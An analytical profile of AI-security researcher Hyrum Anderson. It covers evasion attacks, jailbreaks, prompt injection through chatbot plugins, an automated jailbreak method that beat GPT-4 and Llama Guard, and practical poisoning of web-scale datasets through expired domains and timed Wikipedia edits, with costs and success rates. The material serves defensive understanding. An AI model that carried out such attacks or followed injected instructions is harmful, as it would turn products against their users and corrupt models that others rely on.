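# Hyrum Anderson on AI security: interviews, talks and press coverage, 2023–2025

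## Who Hyrum Anderson is and where he has spoken

Hyrum Anderson is a machine-learning researcher who works on AI security. His field, adversarial machine learning, is the study of how people can deliberately mislead, corrupt or copy machine-learning systems, and how to prevent it. He worked on Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find failures before others do. He then became chief technology officer of Robust Intelligence, a startup that sold protection for AI systems, and moved to the networking company Cisco when it bought the startup in 2024. With Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, a colleague from Microsoft, he wrote *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* (2023), a book about attacks on AI for readers who know little about AI or security. From 2023 to 2025, as companies hurried to build products on language models such as ChatGPT, he explained these attacks in talks,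 podcasts, interviews and company posts.

### Career

Anderson earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of Washington, focusing on signal processing and machine learning. According to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *Hyrum Anderson*, he went on to direct security research at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the security firm Mandiant, and then became chief scientist of Endgame, a cybersecurity company that Elastic later bought. In *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect* (2021), an episode of Microsoft's Security Unlocked podcast, he called himself "a relative newcomer to security" and said that others had been finding weaknesses in machine-learning systems since the mid-2000s.

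He joined them around 2015, asking how an attacker who knew that an anti-malware product relied on machine learning could get past it. One of his answers was to use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to develop variants of malware that a detection model would miss. He also co-founded the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) and helped run a yearly competition in which entrants disguised real malware to evade detection models. His authority comes from this experience of breaking working detectors and watching other people try to do the same.

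Around the start of 2020 he joined Microsoft as principal architect of its Trustworthy Machine Learning group, which included the red team. Accounts differ on who founded the red team. Cisco's *Hyrum Anderson*, the biography beside his company blog posts, says he founded it and chaired its governing board. Two Microsoft podcast episodes, The BlueHat Podcast's *Not with a Bug but with a Sticker* (2023) and Afternoon Cyber Tea's *AI* (2023), presented Siva Kumar as the founder, with Anderson as the other guest. Splunk's *Hyrum Anderson's Blog Posts*, a page from a software company that Cisco owns, calls Anderson a "founding member". Foresight Institute's *Hyrum Anderson* says he "organized" the team and oversaw its first exercises on AI systems in live use. Even Robust Intelligence, Anderson's own employer, wrote in *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, a notice for a joint session on the book,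 that Siva Kumar had founded the team and Anderson had led it.

Anderson's own account fits that last version best. He told Security Unlocked that Siva Kumar had championed the effort inside Microsoft for several years before recruiting him to "co-lead" it. In the first engagement, Anderson joined the red team of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The Azure team gained access, and he broke the model they found. "I was the red team," he said of that period. Siva Kumar recalled on Afternoon Cyber Tea that he was putting the team together and pitching the idea to colleagues in 2019. Most likely, then, Siva Kumar started the team and Anderson carried out its early attacks on models, and "founded" in Cisco's biography is an overstatement. This does little to weaken what Anderson says about red teaming, since nobody disputes that he was there early and ran the work.

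By 2023 Anderson was at Robust Intelligence, first as distinguished engineer and then as chief technology officer. Yaron Singer, a former Harvard professor, co-founded the company with Kojin Oshiba in 2019, and Cisco bought it in August 2024, according to Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*. Cisco made Anderson a director of security and AI engineering.

### The book and its argument

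The book opens in Seattle's Magnuson Park, with a scene that Siva Kumar retold on Afternoon Cyber Tea. Someone holds a stop sign and waits for a car to pass. The sign looks ordinary to a person except for a few graffiti-style stickers, but the car's vision system misreads it.

A vision system of this kind learns from labelled pictures which visual patterns go with which label. Those patterns may differ from the ones a person would use, so an attacker can change the model's answer with an alteration that a driver would ignore. The book's third chapter, *Subtle, Specific, and Ever-Present*, traces the trick to a famous pair of images. Both look like the same panda to a person, but imperceptible changes to one of them make the model label it a gibbon. The stickers apply the same idea on the street. The attacker never touches the car's software, which is the point of the book's title. There may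 be no faulty line of code to correct, and Anderson had already told Security Unlocked that what it even means to patch an AI system is "a really gnarly issue".

The Berkman Klein Center's *Not With A Bug, But With A Sticker* (2023), an announcement of a Harvard talk by Siva Kumar, states the thesis in its strongest form: cybersecurity threats are the most significant risk to the AI systems now in use. The thesis draws on hundreds of interviews with researchers, policy makers, business leaders and national-security experts. The interviews are good evidence of what informed people feared, but weaker evidence for ranking deliberate attack above ordinary error or bias, which need no attacker. A staged demonstration with a stop sign also doesn't show how often anyone tries the trick in earnest.

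The chapter on overtrust makes a less sweeping and better case, which Anderson explained in two steps on Afternoon Cyber Tea. First, when a system does well at the one thing developers trained it to do, people assume it also has abilities in areas for which nobody designed it. He gave the example of a robot that gives directions. People who have come to rely on it in normal conditions keep following it when conditions are no longer normal. Psychologists call this reliance on a machine's answer automation bias. Second, an adversary can exploit the trust users have built up by turning the system against them, even at the task it does well.

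The two steps need different remedies, which is easy to miss when Anderson treats them as one. An organisation can address the first by using a system only for the job its makers trained it to do. That doesn't help with the second, because the car was trained to read stop signs.

Anderson and Siva Kumar wrote this before ChatGPT, as Anderson pointed out, and the first step is dated. "One thing" describes a malware detector or a sign reader well enough. But in *AI Insecurity* (Anderson, 2023), the slides of a talk at Microsoft's BlueHat IL conference, he noted that users can give a generative model a new task just by describing it. That makes the limits of its competence much harder to find, so the warning probably applies more strongly to such models, though the advice to stay inside the trained task is harder to follow.

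Anderson told Afternoon Cyber Tea that he and Siva Kumar were both optimists. He compared AI security with the internet in 1999, when one 15-year-old planted a backdoor in the US Department of Defense and another knocked Amazon, CNN, eBay and Yahoo offline, both for fun. He argued that those attacks were no reason to stay off the internet, because software and its attackers mature together. He made the same point in Unusual Ventures' *How do you Navigate AI Security in an Evolving Landscape?* (2023): "We're co-evolving the systems we build with their security." One reader of the book was more negative, concluding in curtismchale.ca's *Not with a Bug but with a Sticker* that the systems are brittle and the hype overblown. He also complained that the web page with the book's sources had disappeared.

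On a timeline in his BlueHat slides, Anderson placed attackers of AI at 1999, before the mass theft of credit-card data in 2005 and the state-backed espionage of 2013. If attacks on AI follow the same course, pranks will come first, followed by crime and spying. He offered no mechanism that would determine how fast this happens.

### The basic kinds of attack

Anderson sorted attacks on machine-learning models using three properties that security specialists commonly want in a system: confidentiality (it keeps its secrets), integrity (it works correctly) and availability (it stays in service at an acceptable cost).

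The altered stop sign is an integrity attack called evasion, in which someone changes an input so that an already trained model gets it wrong. If f is the model and x the original input, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x) while x + δ still serves his purpose. The sign must still look like a stop sign to people, and the malware must still run. A program searching for δ needs an objective (such as a lower malware score), an optimisation method that proposes changes and keeps the helpful ones, and some direct or indirect access to the model's inputs and outputs. A patient person can also find δ by guessing.

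Data poisoning attacks a model's integrity earlier, by tampering with the training data so that the model misbehaves, which affects everyone who later uses it. Anderson has also worked on how cheaply outsiders can poison large public datasets.

Attacks on confidentiality involve theft. An attacker can use model inversion to work backwards from a finished model to an approximation of its private training data, or model stealing to build a copy of the model itself. The copy is valuable in itself, and the attacker can also practice evasion attacks on it without being observed.

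Anderson listed "sponge examples" under availability. These are inputs crafted to make a model compute for as long as possible. The model's answers may still be correct, but the inputs cause delays and raise the owner's bill. His slide gave the example of increased operating costs on Azure.

The scheme classifies attacks by what happens to the model, but the resulting damage to the business can belong in a different category. In one Microsoft red-team exercise, for example, evading a model led to a denial of service. Anderson therefore also classified attacks by timing. He calls an attack "causative" when it influences the model during training, as poisoning does, and "exploratory" when it works on a finished model, as evasion, inversion and stealing do. On Afternoon Cyber Tea, he also classed the newer attacks on language models as exploratory. These include jailbreaks, in which user input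 gets a model to ignore the limits its developer set, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the model reads and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. This extension was sensible because a model trained well on clean data can still be vulnerable to either attack.

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a fuller taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, with Anderson among its six authors. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2024) had explained the scheme, which classifies an attack by the type of machine learning and the stage of the lifecycle, by the attacker's goals, and by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. Anderson's slides already included stage and goal. The added categories, capabilities and knowledge, matter to a defender because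 an attacker who can alter training data is a different problem from one who can only send questions. Keeping a model secret protects it less than companies once hoped. Siva Kumar told Afternoon Cyber Tea that early defenders kept their models secret, but attackers who knew virtually nothing of a model's internals succeeded anyway.

In a Robust Intelligence post about the company's part in the NIST work, Anderson made fairly modest claims for such classifications. He said that they organise what people understand about attacks and make it easier to communicate and collaborate in a fast-moving field. They list attacks such as sponge examples and phishing tricks without showing how common each one is.

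### Where he spoke, and for whom

Most of Anderson's dated appearances were in 2023, the year the book came out. The transcript of Afternoon Cyber Tea is the best source for his exact words. The BlueHat slides give his claims without the reasoning he gave aloud, and the Unusual Ventures article paraphrases much of what he said in the interview. His April 2023 RSA Conference presentation was a case study of phishing, and Robust Intelligence's *Resource Center* includes a recording with the same title.

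The later record is sparser. Robust Intelligence (2024) advertised a panel at the following year's RSA Conference, and Cisco published posts under his name in 2025. Several recordings are undated. Anderson's *Securing Machine Learning* is a talk on the AI supply chain (the outside datasets, models and software from which an organisation builds an AI product). Robust Intelligence's *Testing to Red Teaming* is a webinar with his colleague Finn Howell, and in its *AI Security Interview Series* he interviews Nick Landers of the security firm Dreadnode.

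| Date | Appearance | Form in which it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, before May | BlueHat IL, talk by Anderson | Slides, video |
| 27 April 2023 | RSA Conference, presentation | Speaker page, video |
| 23 August 2023 | The BlueHat Podcast, with Siva Kumar | Show notes |
| 3 October 2023 | Afternoon Cyber Tea, with Siva Kumar | Full transcript |
| 29 November 2023 | Unusual Ventures, interview | Article |
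| 7 May 2024 | RSA Conference panel, "Getting to True Predictive Risk" | Announcement by Robust Intelligence |
| 20 February 2025 | Cisco post on protection against supply-chain attacks | Written post |
| 24 March 2025 | Cisco post on the NIST taxonomy | Written post |
| 5 August 2025 | Cisco post on its work with the model library Hugging Face | Written post |
| Undated | Jay Shah podcast, interview | Recording |
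| Undated | Robust Intelligence webinar on red teaming | Description, video |
| Undated | Robust Intelligence session on the book, with Siva Kumar | Description, video |
| Undated | Anderson on the AI supply chain, Foresight Institute | Abstract, recording |
| Undated | Robust Intelligence interview with Nick Landers | Description, video |

Hardly any of these hosts had a reason to ask him hard questions. Microsoft, his former employer, ran the BlueHat conference and both 2023 podcasts in the table. Ann Johnson, who presents one of them, Afternoon Cyber Tea, had read the book before publication and urged her listeners to buy it. Robust Intelligence hosted its own sessions. Unusual Ventures, a venture-capital firm, has a general interest in startups but no known stake in Robust Intelligence.

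Anderson, meanwhile, was working for companies that sell AI security products. In *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a profile for the venture-capital firm Sequoia, Warner called Robust Intelligence's product the industry's first AI firewall, a filter that screens a model's inputs and outputs. The company listed JPMorgan Chase, IBM and the US Department of Defense among the organisations that trusted it. On a single page, it advertised its part in writing the NIST taxonomy and offered to make compliance with AI security standards easy. Cisco has done something similar. Anderson co-wrote a post announcing it as a contributor to AIUC-1, a standard meant to put Cisco's own security framework into practice. The book is an exception, since its authors gave the proceeds to charity.

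An interest like this encourages a speaker to make the threat look large and new, so remarks that play it down deserve extra weight. Anderson told Afternoon Cyber Tea that ordinary security hygiene would do much to protect most organisations. In 2021, while still at Microsoft, he told Security Unlocked that real attackers had little use for sophisticated algorithms because guessing was easier. He also thought it "a bit premature" to build tools that detect and repair attacks on AI, because nobody can block an attack that hasn't happened yet. Two years later his employer was selling an AI firewall. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime and let anyone with a browser probe a powerful model, so the shift may well have been sincere as well as convenient.

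## How attackers fool AI systems in practice

Anderson's main empirical claim is that real attackers of AI systems mostly use simple tricks they work out by hand, while academic papers on adversarial machine learning tend to study algorithms that search for an input the model will get wrong. He made this case in his BlueHat slides, in an April 2023 talk at the RSA Conference, and in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a paper he wrote with five co-authors from universities and industry. The idea for the paper followed a July 2022 research seminar on the security of machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues recalled in their conference slides that participants from industry kept saying "Real attackers guess" at the seminar.

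### What an algorithmic attack needs

How an algorithmic attack searches for a useful change depends on the access it has to the model. With a complete copy, the attacker can calculate which changes to make. The simplest way to do so is the fast gradient sign method, one of three that elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, ran against detectors of network intrusions:

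x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and θ the model's internal parameters. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how the loss changes with each part of the input, and the attacker shifts every part by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. "Computing gradients" in the paper's title refers to this.

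Most attackers have no copy of the model. They can only submit inputs and see the scores it returns, so they have to estimate the gradient by trial. The simplest way is to change one feature at a time. A single step then takes 124 queries for a detector with 123 features, the most in elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments. Better search methods need fewer queries, but each one still yields little information. Someone who knows phishing starts with a good guess about what the detector reacts to and uses queries only to check it.

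### Phishing pages in the wild

Anderson gave the RSA talk with Kevin Roundy of the security company Norton. According to Robust Intelligence's abstract for the talk, *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, they presented a study of real phishing sites that evade detection, described 11 tactics that phishers use, and measured how much phishers automate their attacks. The abstract doesn't name the tactics or give the measurement. The paper, which Roundy also co-wrote, has more detail.

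Apruzzese and colleagues began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from gradient computations. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from a phishing detector in live use. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this type works. The detector compares a page's appearance with the websites of known brands. It blocks the page if it's confident that the page imitates one of them, lets the page through if its confidence is low, and sends anything in between to a queue for staff to inspect.

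In July 2022, about 9,000 phishing pages fell into the uncertain zone. The vast majority differed from everything in the training data, so the detector probably struggled because they were new to it, which can happen without anyone tuning them against the model. The researchers also examined 100 pages that looked more deliberate, in which phishers had cropped, masked or stretched logos. Apruzzese and colleagues say these tricks have been known for decades. Such tricks trouble other detectors too. Ji and colleagues (2024) tested six systems that rely on visual similarity against more than 450,000 real phishing sites and found that visible manipulations significantly affected those that look for logos.

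The company's sample consists of pages the detector was unsure about, which limits what it can prove. A successful algorithmic attack could push a page's score well into the safe range, so the detector would let it through and no one would put it in the queue. The study is good evidence that simple tricks trouble a commercial product, but much weaker evidence that phishers don't use algorithms. The researchers acknowledged this in their slides, where they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", a much more cautious claim than the paper's title.

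There is also some disagreement over wording. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reused the 100 pages, cites them as evidence that attackers *are* turning to adversarial machine learning. Anderson could accept that, since his slides class the phishing case as an attack aimed specifically at machine learning. He claims only that the phishers did it by hand.

A phishing page has to fool a person as well as the detector. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages that had evaded a real detector to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others as phishing. Manual tricks such as mangling a logo may therefore get a page past the software but put off the victim, which detection figures don't measure. An imperceptible change wouldn't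 have that drawback, so phishers have at least one reason to want an algorithm that makes such changes.

### The evasion competitions

Anderson helped to run the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, a yearly contest. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) sets out the rules of that year's phishing track. Entrants received ten artificial phishing pages and had to alter the pages' code so that seven increasingly difficult models would each rate them as less than 10% likely to be phishing. The pages had to look exactly the same afterwards. Each success earned a point, for a maximum of 70, and the organisers broke ties in favour of whoever had used fewer queries.

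Four of the nine entrants got full marks, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The organisers' testers had needed about 5,000, even though they knew something about the system's internals. The last-place entrant used 110,222 queries and scored three points.

The security company Kaspersky won with 320 queries. Its team considered training copies of the models and attacking those offline, but a rival already had full marks with 343 queries, and one complete submission used 70. So the team relied on "domain expertise and pure chance". They guessed that the models were more likely to flag pages with many HTML tags and unusual mixtures of characters, and hid the encoded phishing page among verses from the Bible. In the malware track, another Kaspersky team tried a gradient-based attack. It worked well on models the team had trained itself, but five of the six contest models still caught the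 altered files, and the sixth was bad at detecting malware in general.

Anderson said that no purely algorithmic approach had won overall in the competitions through 2021, and that algorithmic approaches used about ten times as many queries as human ones. The use of algorithms still grew from 0% to 40%, which he attributed to awareness, tools and incentives.

The 40% probably rests on very few entries, since he also says that about two of the five highest-ranking solutions used algorithms. Entrants also had an incentive to use them, because Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) offered a bonus prize for the best entry that used Counterfit, the company's own tool for attacking models. The growth shows that people will use algorithms when they are given the software and paid to try it, but it is weak evidence about criminals, who get no such bonus.

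The tenfold gap should also be read with caution, because the tie-break gave entrants a strong reason to save queries. In 2022 the organisers made the phishing track harder and allowed "unlimited" queries, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022). The number of queries also measures only part of the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues noted that the 2021 winner was the last of the leading teams to submit, while the team that used 608 queries was the first, and they concluded that time matters more than queries. They criticised other researchers for overlooking this. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that they found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort, which Anderson's tenfold figure also leaves out.

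### Three incidents

In his BlueHat slides, Anderson rated several incidents by who was behind them, what they wanted and how sophisticated their methods were.

| Incident | Actor | Intent | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's chatbot on Twitter, 2016 | Users of Reddit and 4chan | Defacement | Brute force |
| Propaganda about the Uyghurs that evaded Twitter's abuse detection, 2021 | Allegedly Chinese disinformation agents | Political | Automated, but simple |
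| Fraud against ID.me's face recognition, 2022 | Dishonest people | Unemployment benefits under a fake identity | Wigs and lighting |

Tay learned from its conversations, so users could make it post racist messages by sending it racist messages. The ID.me fraudsters had to get past a face check, and Anderson classed their fraud as an attack on the whole system rather than an evasion of the model.

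He then described the sophistication of all his cases as "manual". That goes too far, because he had just described the Twitter operation as automated. A backup slide on ID.me also mentions masks and deepfakes, and people make deepfakes with software, even if nobody tuned them against the face checker. The cases support the narrower claim that none of these attackers is known to have optimised an input against the model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) surveyed the literature in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* and likewise found only limited evidence of algorithmic attacks in the real world.

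### Hidden algorithms or cheap tricks

One of Anderson's two explanations is that attackers may use algorithms in private while preparing, so defenders see only the finished product. He wondered whether the Twitter operation was an example. The explanation is technically plausible, because attackers can practise on a stolen copy of the target. But it is consistent with almost any incident, so it deserves little weight until somebody catches an attacker with the software. Kaspersky's failure in the malware track also shows that an attack that works on the attacker's own copy may fail against the target.

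His other explanation, that manual attacks are cheaper, has stronger support, both from the contest and from the design of real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues described Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries, and the system delays its response. A spammer may never learn which part stopped him or whether machine learning was involved. An optimiser therefore doesn't get the score it needs to improve an attack.

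Microsoft's red team reached a similar conclusion after more than 80 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. This support isn't fully independent, because Siva Kumar co-wrote the report and the lesson takes its wording from the paper that Anderson co-wrote. The evidence also comes from professional testers rather than criminals, although these testers could have used gradients and often found that they didn't need to.

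The best counterexample is an attack on Google's malware detection in Gmail, described in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of each attachment and send it to the right specialised scanner. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, so the file went to the wrong scanner. Using an algorithm was easier here than the usual alternative of disguising the malware itself, which is laborious. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so an attacker could compute gradients on their own computer without sending Gmail any queries.

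This refines more than refutes Anderson's argument that attackers take the easiest route. That route is usually manual because attackers usually can't get hold of the model. When the defender publishes the model, a manual attack may no longer be the easiest. Nasr and colleagues were Google researchers working with permission, and they knew of very few cases in which actual adversaries had used gradients to harm a live system. In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy still called such access to a model "highly unrealistic" for intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't query.

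The same economics apply to defenders, and Raff and colleagues worked out when a company should accept a less accurate model that resists attack. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by hardening the model. If an attack costs no more than an ordinary mistake, the company breaks even at z = A × p. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as a mistake, the acceptable loss rises to almost nine points. The decision therefore depends heavily on what an attacker stands to gain, so it should be different for a bank than for a shop that recommends shoes.

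The book, however, opens with a stop sign example from academic research that resembles nothing in Anderson's list of incidents. Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, warned about the appeal of such demonstrations and argued that attackers would more likely get in through insecure software. The stop sign helps explain how a model can fail, but the wigs at ID.me would have given readers a better idea of what attackers do.

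### Inside a chatbot product

Language models are even easier to attack by hand, since anyone who can write can do it. Anderson explains how in his slides with a diagram of a chatbot product, which includes much more than the model.

A user's message first passes through an input filter meant to reduce abuse. A topic selector, which may itself be a machine-learning model, then picks a suitable system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) from an index. The product sends the system prompt and the user's message together to the language model. An output filter checks the reply for offensive or copyrighted text. Plugins connect the model to other software, such as a search engine, a database or a restaurant-booking service.

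A jailbreak is contained in the user's message. The model receives the developer's instructions and the user's words as one stretch of text, with no hard barrier to determine which it obeys. Anderson compared language models to computers programmed in ordinary language, which means that every user can program them. He showed jailbreaks that give the model a role to play, ask it to imitate another copy of itself, or disguise words in ways that still influence it. He rated the role-playing kind as low in sophistication, which fits his view of attackers elsewhere.

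Prompt injection can also come through a plugin. In Anderson's example, the user asks the assistant about the day's meetings, the plugin fetches a calendar invitation written by a stranger, and the model follows the instructions hidden in it. A filter that checks only what the user types does not examine the invitation.

Plugins make attacks more serious because the model decides which one to call, what to send it and how to interpret the answer, and Anderson pointed out that nobody can guarantee the model's output. Without plugins, a jailbreak mostly produces text for the person who asked for it, but plugins let a stranger use the assistant to attack its user, and the result may be an action. Bullwinkel and colleagues described one operation in which testers used hand-written injections to discover a product's internal functions, got the model to write a script that ran them, and extracted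 private user data. On Afternoon Cyber Tea, Anderson advised organisations to think about trust boundaries for data, where a system checks everything it accepts, and about "what you're allowing it to do automatically". For a product with plugins, that advice probably matters more than the choice of filter.

### How well filters and training hold up

Companies defend a model by training it to refuse harmful requests and by placing filters around it. The red team's experience with both defences up to October 2024 was discouraging. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that various jailbreaks, including some spread over several turns of conversation, were highly effective against a wide range of models. One model that could read images usually refused to produce illegal content when testers asked in text, but often complied when they placed the same kind of request on an image. More capable models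 are not automatically harder to attack. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak.

Anderson's company, Robust Intelligence, sold an AI firewall, but he and his colleagues there also published evidence that such filters can be beaten. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), which Anderson co-wrote, describes a method that uses one language model to write jailbreaks for another. The method succeeded on 90% of harmful requests to GPT-4, with an average of 28.8 queries each. Its success rate stayed high, with fewer than 50 queries, when the researchers added Llama Guard, a filter that replaces undesirable answers with a refusal. The models and the filter are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But the results show that a filter considered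 state of the art can still fail against an attacker who makes a few dozen attempts.

Gmail is a more hopeful case, though the model there is a file classifier, Magika, rather than a chatbot. After Nasr and colleagues broke Magika, they developed a defence that Google deployed. Against the new version, even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The researchers don't regard the problem as solved, but they aimed to make the attack expensive enough that the model would no longer be the weakest part of the system. This applies Anderson's reasoning about costs to defence. Because someone can always get past an AI firewall, it's fairer to judge one by how expensive it makes an attack.

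That reasoning depends on how much effort an attack takes, however, and automation changes that. In 2023 Anderson could assume that human ingenuity took less effort than automated search. The attack that he and his colleagues built that year combined the two by using a language model to make an educated guess, read the reply and try something better, without gradients or a copy of the target. AI agents that can also use tools extend this from single prompts to longer attacks. Anderson may well remain right that attackers rarely compute gradients, but their other methods are becoming less manual, and an organisation can no longer count on attackers running out of patience. A limit on queries kept Kaspersky from copying the models in 2021, but such a limit offers little protection against an automated attack that needs fewer than 50 queries.

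## Risks in the data and models that organisations take from others

Attackers can start before a product is running, by targeting the datasets and models that a company takes from outsiders. Speaking to Unusual Ventures, Anderson asked how you know that the base model you start from is safe and "operates like it claims to operate".

Companies can rarely find the risks in outside data and models by inspecting them. A dataset may have hundreds of millions of entries, and a large model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read like program code. According to Robust Intelligence's *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023), developers often chose a public model by its reputation or by performance figures that its own author reported.

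### Buying part of a dataset

Researchers had written hundreds of papers on the effects of poisoned training examples, assuming that an attacker could slip them into a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether that was possible in practice. The result is only partly Anderson's, since he was the sixth of nine authors, most of them from Google or ETH Zurich.

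Their first attack, split-view poisoning, exploits the way people distribute very large image collections. LAION-400M, which developers use to train models that connect images with text, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. A later user may get a different image from the one the list's compilers saw. Whoever owns a web domain decides what its addresses return, and when an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can buy it.

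An attacker can control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 images, by buying domains that cost no more than $60 a year in total, or about 0.15 cents an image. The price per image rises once the cheapest domains have been bought. For $1,000, an attacker can control at least 0.05% of the dataset, or about 200,000 images, at up to half a cent each.

For $60 an attacker can control some of the images, but he can't change their captions, so to fool a model he needs addresses whose captions already suit his purpose. Carlini and colleagues tested this kind of attack on their own copy of the dataset. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they found 1,000 captions that mentioned it and replaced the images with a single unrelated picture. The model they trained on this data gave the picture the false label in 60% of cases. In a second test, they got an image filter to treat harmless pictures as indecent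 in 90% of cases. Each target required altering only 0.00025% of the dataset. However, the researchers allowed up to $1,000 for the domains in each test, and each percentage is based on only ten targets.

The team served no harmful data. To count downloads, they bought six expired domains for each dataset they studied and answered every image request with a "404 Not Found" error. More than 800 downloads passed through domains where they could have planted harmful data. Carlini's talk slides, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, show mock server code with a setting called "does_nicholas_feel_evil_today" switched off. The team also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none. The closest match was a domain trader whose server answered image requests with advertisements.

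Others have retold this loosely. An Associated Press story that Fortune ran in August 2023 gave the corrupted share as 0.01% "of a model" and reported that the researchers had posted "bad data" on the domains. The percentage refers to a dataset, and the researchers posted no bad data. On Afternoon Cyber Tea, Siva Kumar named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but the $60 figure is for LAION-400M and a similar image list, COYO-700M. Common Crawl keeps copies of the pages it collects, so someone who buys a domain later can't change the copies already in the archive.

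The security conference Black Hat USA 2023 included a talk on the work. Thinkst's listing of the talk, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), names no speaker, so it doesn't show whether Anderson gave it.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The second attack, frontrunning, needs only brief control of a page. Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots, which developers use for training. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but if the snapshot process copies an article before they undo a malicious edit, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

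The attacker therefore has to predict when the process will reach a particular article. This turns out to be easy, because the process works through the articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady pace, and Wikipedia's operators publish the starting time. Let t₀ be the start of the current snapshot and tᵢ the moment it reaches article i. Then

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

where "prev" marks the same two times in the previous snapshot. If the process copied an article nine hours after the start last time, it will probably do so again.

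Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copying, and that around 32% of corrections take longer than an hour. The attacker has to edit an article before it is copied, but not so early that the edit is undone first. With the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would get into the snapshot. The researchers made no edits themselves, and their figure does not account for the blocks and rate limits that Wikipedia would impose on anyone vandalising on a large scale. It is therefore a poor forecast of a mass attack, and more relevant to an attacker who cares about a few articles and can try each of them repeatedly. Most of the other language editions they examined were easier targets, with a median of 8.2%, and datasets for those languages tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

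### Checking the data

Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers defend against split-view poisoning by adding a cryptographic hash to each address. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The user's software discards every image whose hash no longer matches. Six of the datasets now come with such hashes, and the researchers added the check as an option to the most popular download tool.

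The check rejects many harmless images, because websites resize and re-encode them for ordinary reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Enforcing the check would discard more than 60% of the images that could still be downloaded. The makers of LAION-400M left the check optional for this reason.

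For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release to apply corrections from trusted moderators. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%.

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it exposes no fundamental flaw. The authors replied that the checks were missing from "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade", and that three more datasets had come out without hashes since they first published their findings. The reviewers had a point about novelty, but a company that trains on the data needs to know only whether anyone made the check. Even a matching hash proves only that an image hasn't changed since the publisher recorded the hash, so the image may have been bad from the start.

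Anderson and Siva Kumar surveyed more than 80 organisations for their book. The vast majority had no plan for responding to data poisoning, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune.

### How much poison a language model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the dataset. The 2023 paper measured poison as a share, which suggests that a bigger dataset is harder to poison. The 2025 team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each one contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish.

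With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, about a sixtieth of the 0.01% that the 2023 paper treated as enough. This considerably strengthens Anderson's warning about outside data, since a developer can't dilute the poison just by collecting more text.

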